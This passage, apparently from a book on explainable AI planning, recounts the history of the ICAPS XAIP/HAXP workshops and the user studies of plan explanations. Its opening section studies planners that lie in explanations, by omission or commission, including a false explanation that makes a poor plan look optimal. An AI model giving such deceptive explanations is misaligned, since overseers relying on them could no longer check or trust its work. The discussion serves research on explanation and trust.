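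At the 2019 workshop on explainable planning, Chakraborti and Kambhampati distinguished lies of omission from lies of commission. A program lies by omission when it denies something in its model, such as the existence of a door, and by commission when it makes something up, such as rubble in a clear doorway. In the swimming pool example, a truthful explanation needs two statements, but a lie of either kind needs only one.

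Sreedharan and colleagues use "omission" in a milder sense in their 2024 book. They observe that one could call even a minimal explanation a lie by omission, because it may rely on the user's false beliefs that the system leaves uncorrected. They reserve the word "lie" for information that contradicts the system's own model. This distinction seems sensible, since every explanation leaves something out.

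If an explanation doesn't have to be true, it can also justify a poor plan. Suppose a satisficing planner sends the robot to fetch the key, which takes a minute longer than crossing the yard. To a user who knows that the door is locked, the false statement "the yard is shut" makes this plan look optimal. A method designed to show why a decision was right can therefore also hide that it was wrong, and anyone who relied on the explanation to check the planner would learn nothing from it.

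In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) asked people recruited online what they thought of misleading a teammate in the earthquake scenario. A group of 49 imagined misleading a human, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. Across the scenarios, all three groups split into two camps, for and against. People were somewhat more receptive to white lies in explanations, and about 60% of those who imagined misleading a robot approved of telling it one. When participants were told that the teammate would probably find out, this approval disappeared except where the teammate was a robot.

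Participants gave opinions about an imagined emergency in which lying helps the team, and nobody in the study was deceived, so the results don't show that people would accept lies from a delivery robot. Approval fell when discovery was likely, which suggests that many participants expected the lie to damage trust.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the problem with medicine, where a text attributed to Hippocrates advised doctors to conceal most things from their patients. Support for this practice has declined, and courts have generally ruled against doctors who failed to obtain proper consent. They conclude that designers should avoid such deception or obtain consent to it in advance, and should show that it brings benefits over many interactions. They also stress that someone has to program these lies deliberately.

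That reassurance is weaker when a system learns to predict what users will accept. The 2020 survey warns that without an explicit mental model, explanations may become whatever satisfies users, true or not. The predictor in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* chooses among facts from the planner's own model, which guards against false explanations.

According to the 2019 workshop paper, lying takes more computation than telling the truth. A truthful program chooses only among the differences between the two models, while a lying one can alter any statement in either. If each model has 30 statements and they differ in two, there are 4 combinations for the truth and up to 2⁶⁰, about a billion billion, for lies. ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026), the programme of the same workshop under its later name, lists a paper on this question, *How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?*, by Huanghua Sheng, Pascal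 Bercher and Sarath Sreedharan.

A larger search space does not by itself make a problem harder. A program that may lie can still tell the truth, so its shortest explanation is never longer than the shortest true one, and the search may end sooner. If the lies use only facts and actions already in the models, the problem is still to decide whether some set of changes makes every shorter plan fail, so it stays within Σ₂ᵖ. A program that only has to satisfy the user doesn't need the shortest lie. It can deny that the door exists and run the planner once to check that the yard now looks best.

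## 2018 to 2026: The workshops and conference sessions

Researchers presented four of the papers from the last two sections at the second ICAPS workshop on explainable planning, held in Berkeley, California, on 12 July 2019. The papers covered explanation as a service, goals that cannot be reached, robots that lie, and a learned predictor that replaces the user's written-out mental model. The programmes and calls for papers of this yearly workshop show who worked on the subject and what reasons they gave for it.

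### The first two meetings

ICAPS hosted the first Explainable AI Planning (XAIP) workshop in Delft, the Netherlands, on 25 June 2018. The organisers asked how a system could justify a plan, explain its choice of steps and resources, or explain that no solution exists. They also wanted answers to two questions that people ask while they wait for a plan, "what is the hard part?" and "why is this taking so long?" Both questions are about the planner's search, which mostly interests people who build planners, although a dispatcher may want an answer too.

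The 13 papers in Delft had little in common beyond the theme. Simone Fratini and Nicola Policella wrote about space operations, Felix Lindner and two colleagues about whether a plan is morally permissible, and Sara Manzoni's group about self-driving vehicles and pedestrians.

The second workshop was larger, with 21 papers. The organisers wanted to "mature and broaden the XAIP community" and welcomed work in progress, as ICAPS (2019) records. Their invited speaker, Robert Hoffman, came from the Florida institute that studied the psychology of explanation for DARPA. He asked how anyone could tell whether an explainable system was any good, and proposed measuring six things:

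- how good the explanations are
- whether users are satisfied with them
- how well users understand the system
- how curiosity leads users to look for explanations
- whether users trust and rely on the system to an appropriate degree
- how well the person and the system perform together

Chakraborti and colleagues drew on both meetings for their 2020 survey. In the introduction, they describe the founding of the workshop as one of the planning community's recent responses to the demand for explanation. The survey is an insiders' account, because at least one of its three authors co-wrote 10 of the 34 papers from the first two editions.

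Jörg Hoffmann of Saarland University described the same trend in the abstract of a talk (Hoffmann, 2020, in *PFIA 2020*), writing that explainable planning had attracted interest for more than a decade and had recently gained speed along with explainable AI in general.

### User interfaces and a pandemic

ICAPS 2020 was planned for Nancy, France, but the pandemic delayed it until October and moved it online. Chakraborti (2020), in *XAIP 2020*, announced user interfaces as the workshop's special theme because of their "inseparable role" in explanation. He asked for work on displaying plans and schedules, on tools that let a person and a planner build a plan together, and on measuring how readable a plan is. He also asked for work on using planners to help design interfaces or to recognise what their users are trying to do.

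The theme addressed a weakness in the methods of the previous years, which mostly produced a list of facts or a second plan. Their designers paid less attention to how a person would understand this output.

Registration was free that year. In *XAIP 2020 tomorrow*, Chakraborti (2020) announced talks by Ofra Amir, Alan Fern and Cynthia Rudin. For 2021 the organisers invited Been Kim of Google and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the workshop dates moved from June to August (ICAPS, 2021). User interfaces remained a topic in 2021 and 2022, but the organisers cut them to two lines in the 2022 call (ICAPS, 2022).

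### From XAIP to HAXP

In *Call for Papers*, Sreedharan (2023) introduced a new name for the workshop, Human-Aware and Explainable Planning (HAXP). That year it also merged with a workshop on plan, activity and intent recognition. Recognition reverses the planner's task by inferring a person's goal from the actions they have taken. The organisers gave no reason for the merger, but the subjects overlap, since a program that explains a plan needs some idea of what its user wants and believes.

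The new scope was much wider and included scheduling and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. In 2018, nearly every topic in the call concerned explanation in some way. By 2023, only three of the 17 topics listed by ICAPS mentioned explanation or explainability.

The next table lists every edition. The paper counts come from the published programmes and lists of accepted papers. The calls for 2020 to 2022 contain no counts because they went out before the organisers had accepted any papers. The last column gives the number of titles that contain "explain", "explanation" or a related form such as "explainability".

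| Year | Name | Place | Invited speakers | Papers | "Explain" in the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | XAIP | Delft | David Aha | 13 | 8 |
| 2019 | XAIP | Berkeley | Robert Hoffman | 21 | 14 |
| 2020 | XAIP | Online | Ofra Amir, Alan Fern, Cynthia Rudin | – | – |
| 2021 | XAIP | Not stated in the calls | Been Kim, Steve Chien | – | – |
| 2022 | XAIP | Online | None named in the call | – | – |
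| 2023 | HAXP | Prague | One talk, "Explaining Numeric Flaws in Plans" | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | HAXP | Banff | None listed | 10 | 0 |
| 2025 | HAXP | Melbourne | None listed | 7 | 4 |
| 2026 | HAXP | Dublin | Mohan Sridharan, Mark Keane | 9 | 4 |

The title count is crude. It misses, for instance, the 2026 paper on lying in model reconciliation and a 2024 paper on estimating what a user believes during an argument with the system. Even so, the share of papers with explanation in their titles fell from about two thirds in 2018 and 2019 to less than a third in 2023. The Banff programme, which ICAPS published in 2024, included papers on routes for electric vehicles, robots that keep visitors engaged, and plans whose actions all cost the same. These subjects belong to planning for and around people, but the programme had little on explanation.

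Explanation became somewhat more prominent again in the next two years. The 2025 programme, from ICAPS, had a paper on explaining plans through recommendations and another on how people explain differences between plans. In 2026 the organisers invited Mark Keane of University College Dublin to talk about "semi-factual" explanations, which state what could have been different without changing the outcome. In an example from ICAPS, a bank refuses a customer a loan of $5,000 and explains that it would have refused even $100. The customer had assumed that the amount was the problem, so the explanation raises the question of what the real reason was, which the bank might answer by citing the customer's credit score.

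The parcel robot could give a similar explanation, "Even if the yard took half a minute longer, I would still cross it." This is true because 7.5 minutes is less than the 8 minutes by way of the desk. But a user who doesn't know about the lock, and expects a 4-minute trip through the hall, will find it baffling. Keane argues that explanations of plans often come in series, and that researchers should study how one explanation creates the need for the next.

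### From building trust to calibrating it

The calls for papers are the best record of the workshop's official motives, although organisers tend to copy the text from year to year. The 2018 call listed two reasons for working on explanation: joint problem-solving, and "building trust" as people gave AI systems more authority and responsibility. The 2019 and 2020 calls contained the same reasons, but "competence" replaced "authority".

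Trust then disappeared from the workshop's calls for two years. Sreedharan (2021), in *XAIP @ ICAPS 2021*, began with the growth of explainable AI "from classification tasks to more complex decision-making processes". This opening justified the workshop by saying that the wider field was moving towards decision-making, planning's own subject, and made no claim about what explanations do for people. The 2022 call used the same opening, and both calls listed "ethical quandaries" as a new topic.

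The call for papers mentioned trust again in 2023, this time as "building and calibrating trust", and every edition since has used that phrase. DARPA and Hoffman had adopted calibrated trust as an aim several years earlier. The new wording doesn't show that the papers began to measure calibration.

Accountability is not among the stated aims of any edition from 2018 to 2026, and it is absent from the topic lists for 2018 and for every year from 2020 on. The calls mention responsibility, but as something people hand over to machines. They don't discuss which person or organisation remains answerable after that, or whether an explanation would help anyone hold them to account.

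A few topics in the calls come close to accountability. Since 2023 the list has included explaining the allocation of work and resources to "human stakeholders", a term broad enough to include a nurse who receives a rota but never uses the scheduling program. Another entry is "safety, ethics, fairness, transparency and responsible behavior generation". The calls don't name accountability itself, which suggests that the organisers did not regard it as one of the field's main purposes, though they might still have accepted work on it under either entry.

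ICAPS also held separate workshops on reliability. Its 2022 *Workshop Program* lists one on reliable data-driven planning, with Jörg Hoffmann among the organisers, and there was a workshop on reliability in planning and learning in both 2025 and 2026. People who study whether a planner works can therefore attend different meetings from those who study whether users trust it, although calibrated trust depends on both questions.

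### A small circle of groups

A few research groups have produced much of the workshop's research and provided most of its leaders. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed model reconciliation, and Daniele Magazzeni's group at King's College London developed explanation by comparison. In 2019 Kambhampati co-wrote six of the 21 papers and Magazzeni four others. The work on conflicts between goals was based at Saarland University. A fourth group, around William Yeoh at Washington University in St. Louis, has studied explanation with logic and formal argument.

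At the start, in 2018, four of the 12 programme committee members worked for US government laboratories, two for NASA and two for the Naval Research Laboratory.

The workshop has had a steering committee since at least 2023, with the same six members in 2023, 2025 and 2026: Jeremy Frank of NASA, Claudia Goldman, Hoffmann, Kambhampati, Smith and Yeoh. Goldman worked for General Motors when she joined and later moved to the Hebrew University. Younger researchers organise each year's workshop. Benjamin Krarup, Alan Lindsay, Silvia Tulli and Stylianos Loukas Vasileiou were among the organisers for 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025 and 2026.

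Such continuity keeps a small meeting going, but it also means that many of the people who choose the papers, write them and define the topics know each other well. In 2019 and 2023 the organisers let authors choose whether to put their names on submissions. They have required anonymous submissions since 2024, but in a field this small a reviewer can often guess who wrote a paper.

There is little public information about funding. The workshop's calls list no sponsors, and the programmes don't identify the grants behind individual papers. The conference's sponsors are better documented, and in 2025 and 2026 they included the US National Science Foundation, JPMorgan Chase and the *Artificial Intelligence* journal. David Smith, whose idea of iterative planning shaped much of the field, is listed as a private sponsor in 2022, 2025 and 2026.

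### Explanation in the main conference

In 2022, explainable planning seemed to have gained acceptance by the main conference, which is harder to get than a workshop. That year ICAPS introduced a special track on human-aware planning, led by Kambhampati and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A special track has its own reviewers, who know the subject. ICAPS's *Preface* (2022) lists explainable planning among the track's topics and names it as one of the recent research trends reflected in the accepted papers.

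The track did not last. ICAPS's *Proceedings of the Thirty-Third International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling* (2023) has special tracks for industry, learning and robotics, but none for human-aware planning.

In 2025 ICAPS sorted submissions by topic tags instead. According to ICAPS's *Preface* (2025), the conference accepted 51 of 228 submissions overall. It accepted 29 of the 75 on abstract models of planning and none of the five on the human-aware topic.

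This result may be due to chance. If each of the five had the conference's average chance of acceptance, about 22%, all five would still have been rejected about 28% of the time. The tags are also an incomplete record. Authors could choose several, yet the six topics add up to only 199 submissions, so at least 29 of the 228 are not counted under any topic. A paper on explanation also did not have to carry the human-aware tag. For example, a proof about the complexity of model reconciliation might fit better under abstract models.

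The low number of submissions matters more than the rejections. Only about one submission in 46 carried the human-aware tag, three years after the conference had given the subject its own track. The 41 subject keywords that authors could select included one for planning with large language models but none specifically for explanation.

Son Tran, one of the same conference's three invited speakers, also addressed the subject in a talk on the path from reasoning about actions to "Planning and Model Reconciliation and Beyond". Tran, Vasileiou and Yeoh had written a paper on generating explanations with logic for the 2019 workshop.

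ICAPS brought back the human-aware track in 2026. The ICAPS *Call for Papers* names Yeoh and Reuth Mirsky of Tufts University as the track's chairs. That year's conference was the largest of the three for which numbers are given here.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted papers | Place of human-aware planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAPS 2022 | 277 | 85 | New special track |
| ICAPS 2025 | 228 | 51 | Topic tag, with 5 submissions and none accepted |
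| ICAPS 2026 | 397 | 90 | Special track again |

ICAPS's *Preface* (2026) lists human-aware planning among current research trends, where the 2022 list had explainable planning. The workshop's organisers had made the same change in 2023, and in both cases explanation became one part of a larger subject.

Three of the papers accepted in 2026 have explanation in the title (ICAPS, 2026). In one, Sreedharan and Pascal Bercher translate model reconciliation into two existing kinds of planning problem. Krarup and his colleagues at King's College London wrote the other two, both about explaining why one plan is better than another. They had presented one of these, a user study, at the workshop in Melbourne seven months earlier.

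Muppasani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) taught a half-day tutorial in Dublin, *Planning Ontology*, on storing planning knowledge in a form that programs can query and using it for explanations.

### Sister workshops

Planning researchers who work on explanation have always had other places to present. The oldest is the workshop on explainable AI at IJCAI, where Fox and colleagues named the field in 2017. Magazzeni (2018) forwarded the call for its second edition, *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)*, to planning researchers. The call's stated aim was to improve "the user's performance on a related task". This is a more demanding goal than trust, because anyone can measure whether it has been met. Its example was a delivery drone that explains to its remote operator why it is operating normally and when it will behave differently.

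In 2020, papers accepted to the IJCAI and ICAPS workshops could be presented at both meetings. According to IJCAI, two of its papers that year were about explaining machine learning to outside stakeholders and about interactive explanations of learned systems. The exchange therefore gave planning researchers an audience that mostly worked on other kinds of AI. IJCAI still had a workshop on explainable AI in 2022, according to its *Accepted Workshops* (2022).

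AAMAS, the conference on autonomous agents, has a workshop on explainable and transparent agents called EXTRAAMAS. Its subject overlaps with explainable planning wherever an agent has to explain its actions, whether it chose them with a planner or a learned policy. AAAI also held a workshop series on "explainable agency", a term Langley and colleagues introduced in 2017. The first edition, described in AAAI's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2021), took place online in February 2021. AAAI's *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2022) lists Kambhampati and the philosopher Laurie Paul on a panel about explanation and causality.

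A fifth workshop, XLoKR (2020), dealt with systems that reason in formal logic and was attached to the conference on knowledge representation. Tim Miller spoke there about the future of explainable AI, using examples from reinforcement learning. By early 2021, someone with a new method for explaining plans could choose among five specialist workshops as well as the main conferences and journals.

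### Why the programmes shrank

ICAPS's *XAIP Workshops*, the website that archives the workshop's early editions, describes explainable planning as "receiving growing attention" and cites the success of the workshops as evidence. By that standard, attention has since fallen, as the ICAPS workshop accepted 21 papers in 2019 and between 7 and 13 in each year from 2023 to 2026.

The number of accepted papers could have fallen because selection became stricter or because interest declined. The organisers did not publish how many papers they received, so the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Counts for three years are also missing, and 2019 may have been an exceptional year, since the first edition had only 13 papers.

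Much of the drop can be traced to the loss of two unusually productive contributors, Kambhampati and Magazzeni. Between them, they co-wrote four of the papers in 2018 and ten in 2019, but none from 2023 to 2026. Without their papers, the totals are 9, 11, 13, 10, 7 and 9, which is nearly flat. By 2022 Magazzeni was working for J.P. Morgan, and Maria Fox, first author on the paper that named the field, was working for the British Antarctic Survey. Former students and colleagues, especially Sreedharan, kept contributing papers, which the later totals include.

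There is still a case for decline. With the same papers left out, 6 papers mentioned explanation in their titles in 2018 and 8 in 2019, but no later year had more than 4. The workshop also kept its size partly by accepting papers on other subjects. The merger should have brought in new papers, and at least three of the 13 in Prague were about recognising people's plans or intentions.

Some of the missing work went to stronger venues. Several methods from the 2019 programme later appeared in fuller form, including the King's College London group's comparison of plans, which became a journal article in 2021. The user study first presented at the Melbourne workshop later appeared at the main conference in Dublin. Authors at the 2024 workshop could submit extended versions to a special collection on explainable sequential decisions in the journal *Neural Computing and Applications*. Workshops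 are meant to lead to fuller publications, and a maturing field may need them less. But only three of the 90 papers at ICAPS 2026 are on explanation, and it would take a count of papers at AAAI, IJCAI and the journals to show whether those venues make up the difference.

Travel probably explains only part of the workshop's decline. The organisers have required at least one author of each paper to attend and to register for the whole conference, but that rule already applied in 2019, when the workshop was at its largest. The 2025 workshop was in Melbourne, far from most of the groups involved, and the main conference was small that year too. Distance may explain that low point but not the weak recovery in 2026, when submissions to the conference rose by 74%, from 228 to 397, while the workshop went from seven papers to nine. The timetable may have deterred some people in 2026, because authors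 learned of their acceptance only 18 days before the workshop.

Competition from research on language models is easier to date than to measure. Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 conference had a workshop on the subject. ICAPS had one in 2025, and ICAPS's *[Final CFP] 3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) is the call for its third edition. It competes for the same researchers, and it too accepts unfinished work. But submissions to the Prague workshop closed on 31 March 2023, only four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the programme had already fallen to 13 papers. Language models also brought work to HAXP, which added them to its topics in 2024. They feature in the titles of one paper that year and two in each of the next two years, including *Can LLMs Explain Plans Well?*

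The conference had 10 workshops in 2021, according to ICAPS (2021), and 12 in 2026, so authors did not gain many alternatives there. The departure of two leading contributors accounts for most of the fall in the totals, and publication elsewhere accounts for some of the rest. Neither explains why fewer of the remaining authors chose explanation as their subject. By that measure, interest within the workshop has declined since 2019, even as the conference has come to treat planning for people as an established part of its work.

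## 2017 to 2026: What tests with people have shown

Researchers justified explainable planning by arguing that explanations would help people understand plans and trust them to the right degree. Only tests with people can show whether explanations do this, and such tests seem to be rare in explainable AI as a whole. In 2025, Suh and colleagues reported that fewer than 1% of the explainable AI papers they found tested their explanations on people.

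They narrowed the 18,254 papers with a second search, which picked out those whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each paper this search found, setting aside 16 that were off topic, such as philosophical arguments.

| Papers | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| On explainable AI | 18,254 | 100% |
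| With a phrase that suggests a test with people | 253 | 1.39% |
| Also on topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Tested their explanations on people | 128 | 0.70% |

The final figure is right only if none of the 18,001 papers that the second search left out included a test, which is very unlikely. That search didn't look for "user study" or "participants", and authors often describe a test without mentioning it in the abstract. Two of the main tests in explainable planning, from 2019 and 2022, are missing from the 18,254 papers because their titles and abstracts don't use the phrases that the first search looked for.

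Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine tests out of ten, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite Nauta and others, who reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five included a test with users. That is almost 30 times the share Suh and colleagues found. Papers at leading conferences may include tests more often than most, but this could hardly explain the whole difference. The true share is probably well above 1%, though still a minority.

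Some of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts, or on students standing in for the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some researchers only asked people a yes-or-no question about whether the method was explainable. Others compared their method with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

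### What a test can measure

For the parcel robot's explanation "the door is locked", the six measures that Robert Hoffman proposed at the 2019 planning workshop might look like this:

| Measure | What a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | Is the door really locked, and would the robot go through the hall if it weren't? |
| Satisfaction | Does the dispatcher say that the explanation is good? |
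| Understanding | Can the dispatcher predict the robot's route on a day when the door is open? |
| Curiosity | Does the dispatcher go on to ask about the key? |
| Appropriate reliance | Does the dispatcher accept good routes and overrule bad ones? |
| Joint performance | Do parcels arrive sooner than they would without explanations? |

Satisfaction is the easiest of the six to measure, because it takes only a questionnaire, but it is a poor substitute for the other five. A dispatcher may be happy with a false explanation, or may like a true one and still be unable to predict tomorrow's route.

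Studies outside planning have also found that people often rate explanations well without performing any better. Müller (2024) cites several such findings in the introduction to *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of tests of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a neural network's decision. In one case, people gave the higher rating to the method that helped them less.

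### Understanding: judging a robot's route

Planning researchers have tested their explanations more often than one might expect from the 0.7%. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, ICAPS 2022) listed nine earlier user studies of explainable planning. The evidence was narrow, however. Chakraborti or Sreedharan was the first author of six of the nine studies, and six used only one type of planning problem.

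One of the nine was the 2019 study in which Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation, which to their knowledge had not been tested with people before. Twenty-seven people, most of them young men, played the commander in a mock search-and-rescue mission. The commander stayed outside a damaged building with only its old floor plan while a robot moved through it. On each of 12 maps, the robot showed its route, and the participant decided whether it was the best route or merely one that worked. Participants could first ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map, or they could pass.

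Participants earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they received. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible. Points counted towards a bonus of up to $10.

These rules gave people good reason to ask. If a participant has a probability *p* of being right without help, answering at once earns on average

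50*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 20

An explanation that removes all doubt guarantees 45 points. Asking therefore gives a higher expected score when 70*p* − 20 is less than 45, or when the participant is less than about 93% sure.

The robot gave three kinds of explanation. One listed every difference between the maps, and another gave the smallest set of corrections that showed that the route was the best. The third was partial, and on five of the maps it showed only that the route would work. Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice", whichever kind they received.

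The results for partial explanations are the most informative, because participants had to notice that something was still unproven. After a complete explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best one, so a participant who simply believed the robot would have made no mistakes.

The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show how many people would have been right anyway. The researchers also did not have to find out the user's mental model, because they had supplied it as a map.

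About 40% of the time, participants asked for no explanation even though a better route was available on their own map and the theory predicted that they would ask. Chakraborti and colleagues think this was mostly because people are limited in what they can work out. For example, a commander who doesn't notice the shorter route has no reason to ask for an explanation. The method does not take these limits into account.

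Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their map. The researchers attribute this to the caution that the game encouraged and to the effort of checking a route. This is a problem for explicable behaviour, which is meant to make explanations unnecessary. Participants still asked less often about these routes than about unexpected ones, so the approach reduced the need for explanation but did not remove it.

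The results support the limited claim that people can use corrections to a map to judge a route. The researchers chose map routes partly because routes are unusually easy to judge, while they thought logistics problems would need experts. The researchers did not ask participants to predict the robot's next route, so the study does not show whether people understood the robot any better afterwards.

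### Which explanations people give and prefer

In another part of the same study, 22 students took the robot's place. Each had to explain 12 routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on it. Chakraborti and colleagues expected the students to leave out irrelevant details, as the researchers' algorithm does, but the 12 who were free to choose what to mark mostly marked every difference. The researchers told the other ten to use as little information as possible, and most of that group produced minimal explanations.

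This counts against the idea that a minimal explanation is the natural one, at least when the full list is short and nobody is in a hurry. It is weaker evidence that people explain by correcting each other's beliefs, because the researchers had asked for corrections to the map. Most students agreed that the corrections were necessary, but fewer thought them sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the cost of the route with the alternatives, as the King's College London group's method does. People may want corrections and comparisons together.

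The kind of correction also matters to people. A two-page report by Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions. For the Fetch robot, for example, "tucking the arm lowers the torso" describes an effect, while "the torso is raised" would describe the starting state.

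Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, found that some participants had strong preferences that went against those of the group as a whole. They concluded that giving everyone the majority's choice would be inappropriate, and that explanations have to suit the individual.

ICAPS lists two user studies on related questions from the 2025 planning workshop. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, by Krarup and four colleagues, examines the explanations people give, whereas the group's 2021 article had collected the questions people ask about plans. The new study addresses a gap in the group's earlier programs, which left users to work out for themselves why one plan was better.

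The other study, *When Humans Revise Their Beliefs, Explanations Matter*, by Stylianos Loukas Vasileiou and three colleagues, reached the conclusion stated in its title. How people revise their beliefs matters for model reconciliation, which assumes that someone who learns one fact will correct their belief about it and leave the rest of their mental model alone. Real users may change other beliefs too. A dispatcher who hears that the hall door is locked might also conclude that the porter has gone home and that nobody can fetch the key. The program's picture of the dispatcher's beliefs would then be wrong after its first explanation.

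Mark Keane discussed "even if" explanations at the 2026 workshop. In the abstract of his talk, published by ICAPS, he reports that people preferred to get a further explanation along with the "even if" statement. Like the other findings about preference, this does not show that people understood the decision better.

### Decision quality: trading one goal for another

The best evidence that explanations improve decisions comes from research on conflicts between goals. The 2020 paper *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* reports a first test with six planning researchers, all from the group at Saarland University that developed the method. They chose goals for two delivery trucks with limited fuel. Each goal was worth between one and three points, and the researchers had ten attempts to find a plan with a high total score.

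Only three of the six researchers could ask why the plan did not meet a goal. All three reached 9 points, after 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three without explanations, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten attempts and averaged 8.5 points. With the person who gave up included, the group averaged 7.3 points.

Six colleagues of the inventors are too few to prove anything, and the paper describes the study as preliminary. The study was more useful for finding faults in the tool. Almost everyone began by choosing a set of goals that no plan could achieve, and the tool couldn't help at that point because it could answer questions only about an existing plan. Everyone who used the explanations wanted the answers displayed more clearly, especially when there were several conflicts. At the 2026 workshop, according to ICAPS, members of the group were still working on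 how to present these explanations.

In the next tests, reported in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues recruited people online and tested 40 on each of three problems. Those given explanations tended to find better combinations of goals, especially if they had used the tool before.

The 2022 study was larger, with 100 runs on each problem, half with explanations and half without. "Transport" involved delivering packages with limited fuel. In "Parent's Afternoon", a parent had to fit children's activities and shopping into one afternoon. "Rovers" involved collecting data on Mars and sending it back with limited power and time. Participants received £5, plus up to £2.50 for finding a good plan.

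The table gives the *p*-values for the difference in average points. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if explanations had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| Problem | Conflicts between goals | *p* after 9 minutes | *p* after 18 minutes | *p* after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
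| Parent's Afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transport | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rovers | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In Parent's Afternoon, the group with explanations was ahead throughout. In Transport, the groups started level, but people without explanations stopped improving sooner, and the difference was significant from 15 minutes on. In Rovers, people with explanations progressed faster at first, but the others caught up, and the difference was not significant.

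Eifler and colleagues attributed the Rovers result to participants' inexperience with the tool on the most complicated of the three problems. People who had already taken part in another problem did better on Rovers, and the advantage from explanations was larger among them, though still not significant. But these people had chosen to come back, so they may have been more capable or motivated to begin with.

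The paper on the smaller study suggests another possible reason. Its Rovers problem had more conflicts between just two goals than the other problems did, and such conflicts are easy to find and remember. People without explanations could have found many of them by trial and error, which would fit how they caught up.

The comparison also has a flaw that favours explanations. The researchers excluded anyone in the explanation group who never asked a question. People who don't ask may be less interested in the task or may find the tool confusing, and the group without explanations probably included similar people, whom the researchers could not identify. The study therefore compares people who used explanations with everyone who had none. Comparing everyone offered explanations with everyone not offered them would show what happens when a company adds explanations to its planning software,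 and the gain might be smaller.

The same study shows why satisfaction is a poor measure. Participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at 6 out of 7 on average for all three problems, including Rovers, where explanations brought no significant gain. A researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations worked equally well for all three.

Eifler and colleagues also asked the participants who received no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers were about conflicts between goals, which the other group's explanations covered. Another 14% were about the rules of the problem, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. The method assumes that users already know these rules. Model reconciliation could explain them, which suggests that a practical tool would need both methods.

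The method is designed for experts who are still working out what they want, but the participants were laypeople who got a fixed number of points for each goal. A program could therefore have found the best plan without help from people. NASA staff would have been ideal for the Rovers problem, but administrative obstacles ruled them out. The study shows that explanations can help laypeople solve some puzzles about conflicting goals, but it remains to be seen whether they help a team of geologists and engineers agree on a rover's next day of work.

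The software for such experiments has become easier to use. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* describes a platform that participants can open in a web browser without installing anything.

### The Beluga challenge

The Beluga challenge, a competition about planning in aircraft logistics, has a part on explainability, which brings explanation closer to industrial work. *Explainable Planning via Counterfactual Task Analysis for the Beluga Challenge and Beyond*, by Elliot Gestrin and five colleagues, is in the 2025 ICAPS workshop programme. A counterfactual analysis works out what would happen if the task were different, for example if a shipment arrived a day later.

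A shared industrial problem gives researchers the common test they lacked in 2012. A competition can rank explanations for correctness, speed or clarity. To find out whether the explanations improve decisions, researchers would still have to compare the decisions of logistics staff who receive them with those of staff who use the same planner without them.

### Trust and over-reliance

There is less evidence about trust than about decisions. In the 2019 search-and-rescue study, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. The abstract of a 2018 preprint included a promise to show how trust develops between a person and a robot. The published version omitted it and left the effect of longer interaction on trust to future work.

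In the 2019 study, the robot deserved people's trust because its routes all worked and its explanations were true. But the questionnaire results would have been the same if the participants had become less critical. To distinguish deserved trust from less critical judgment, a study has to include some bad plans and record whether people reject them.

Research on other kinds of AI has found that explanations can worsen over-reliance, where people follow a system's advice even though it is wrong. In studies that Müller cites, people shown saliency maps agreed uncritically with a network's incorrect answers. In others, the maps raised people's trust in the system without improving the results that people and system achieved together.

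The review covers 68 user studies from 52 publications. Saliency maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference, and in some studies made it worse. When people classified images with the system's help, the maps usually helped only if the system was right. When people judged the system itself, for example by predicting its answers, the maps usually helped only if it was wrong. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect.

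Müller also summarises two broader reviews, neither of which found that explanations improved performance overall. One of them, by Schemmer and others, found that people using a system that gave explanations did better than people working alone, but no better than people using the same system without explanations, so the benefit came from the system's advice. The lack of a group without explanations is therefore a serious gap in the 2019 planning study, and the 2022 study, which had such a group, is stronger evidence.

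These results may not carry over to planning. A saliency map shows which parts of the input influenced a network's output, but not how. A planning explanation such as "The door is locked" is a claim that someone can check. The other broad review, by Fok and Weld, suggests that being able to check an explanation matters a great deal, because explanations help only as far as they let people verify the system's answer. By that standard, planning explanations ought to do better than saliency maps.

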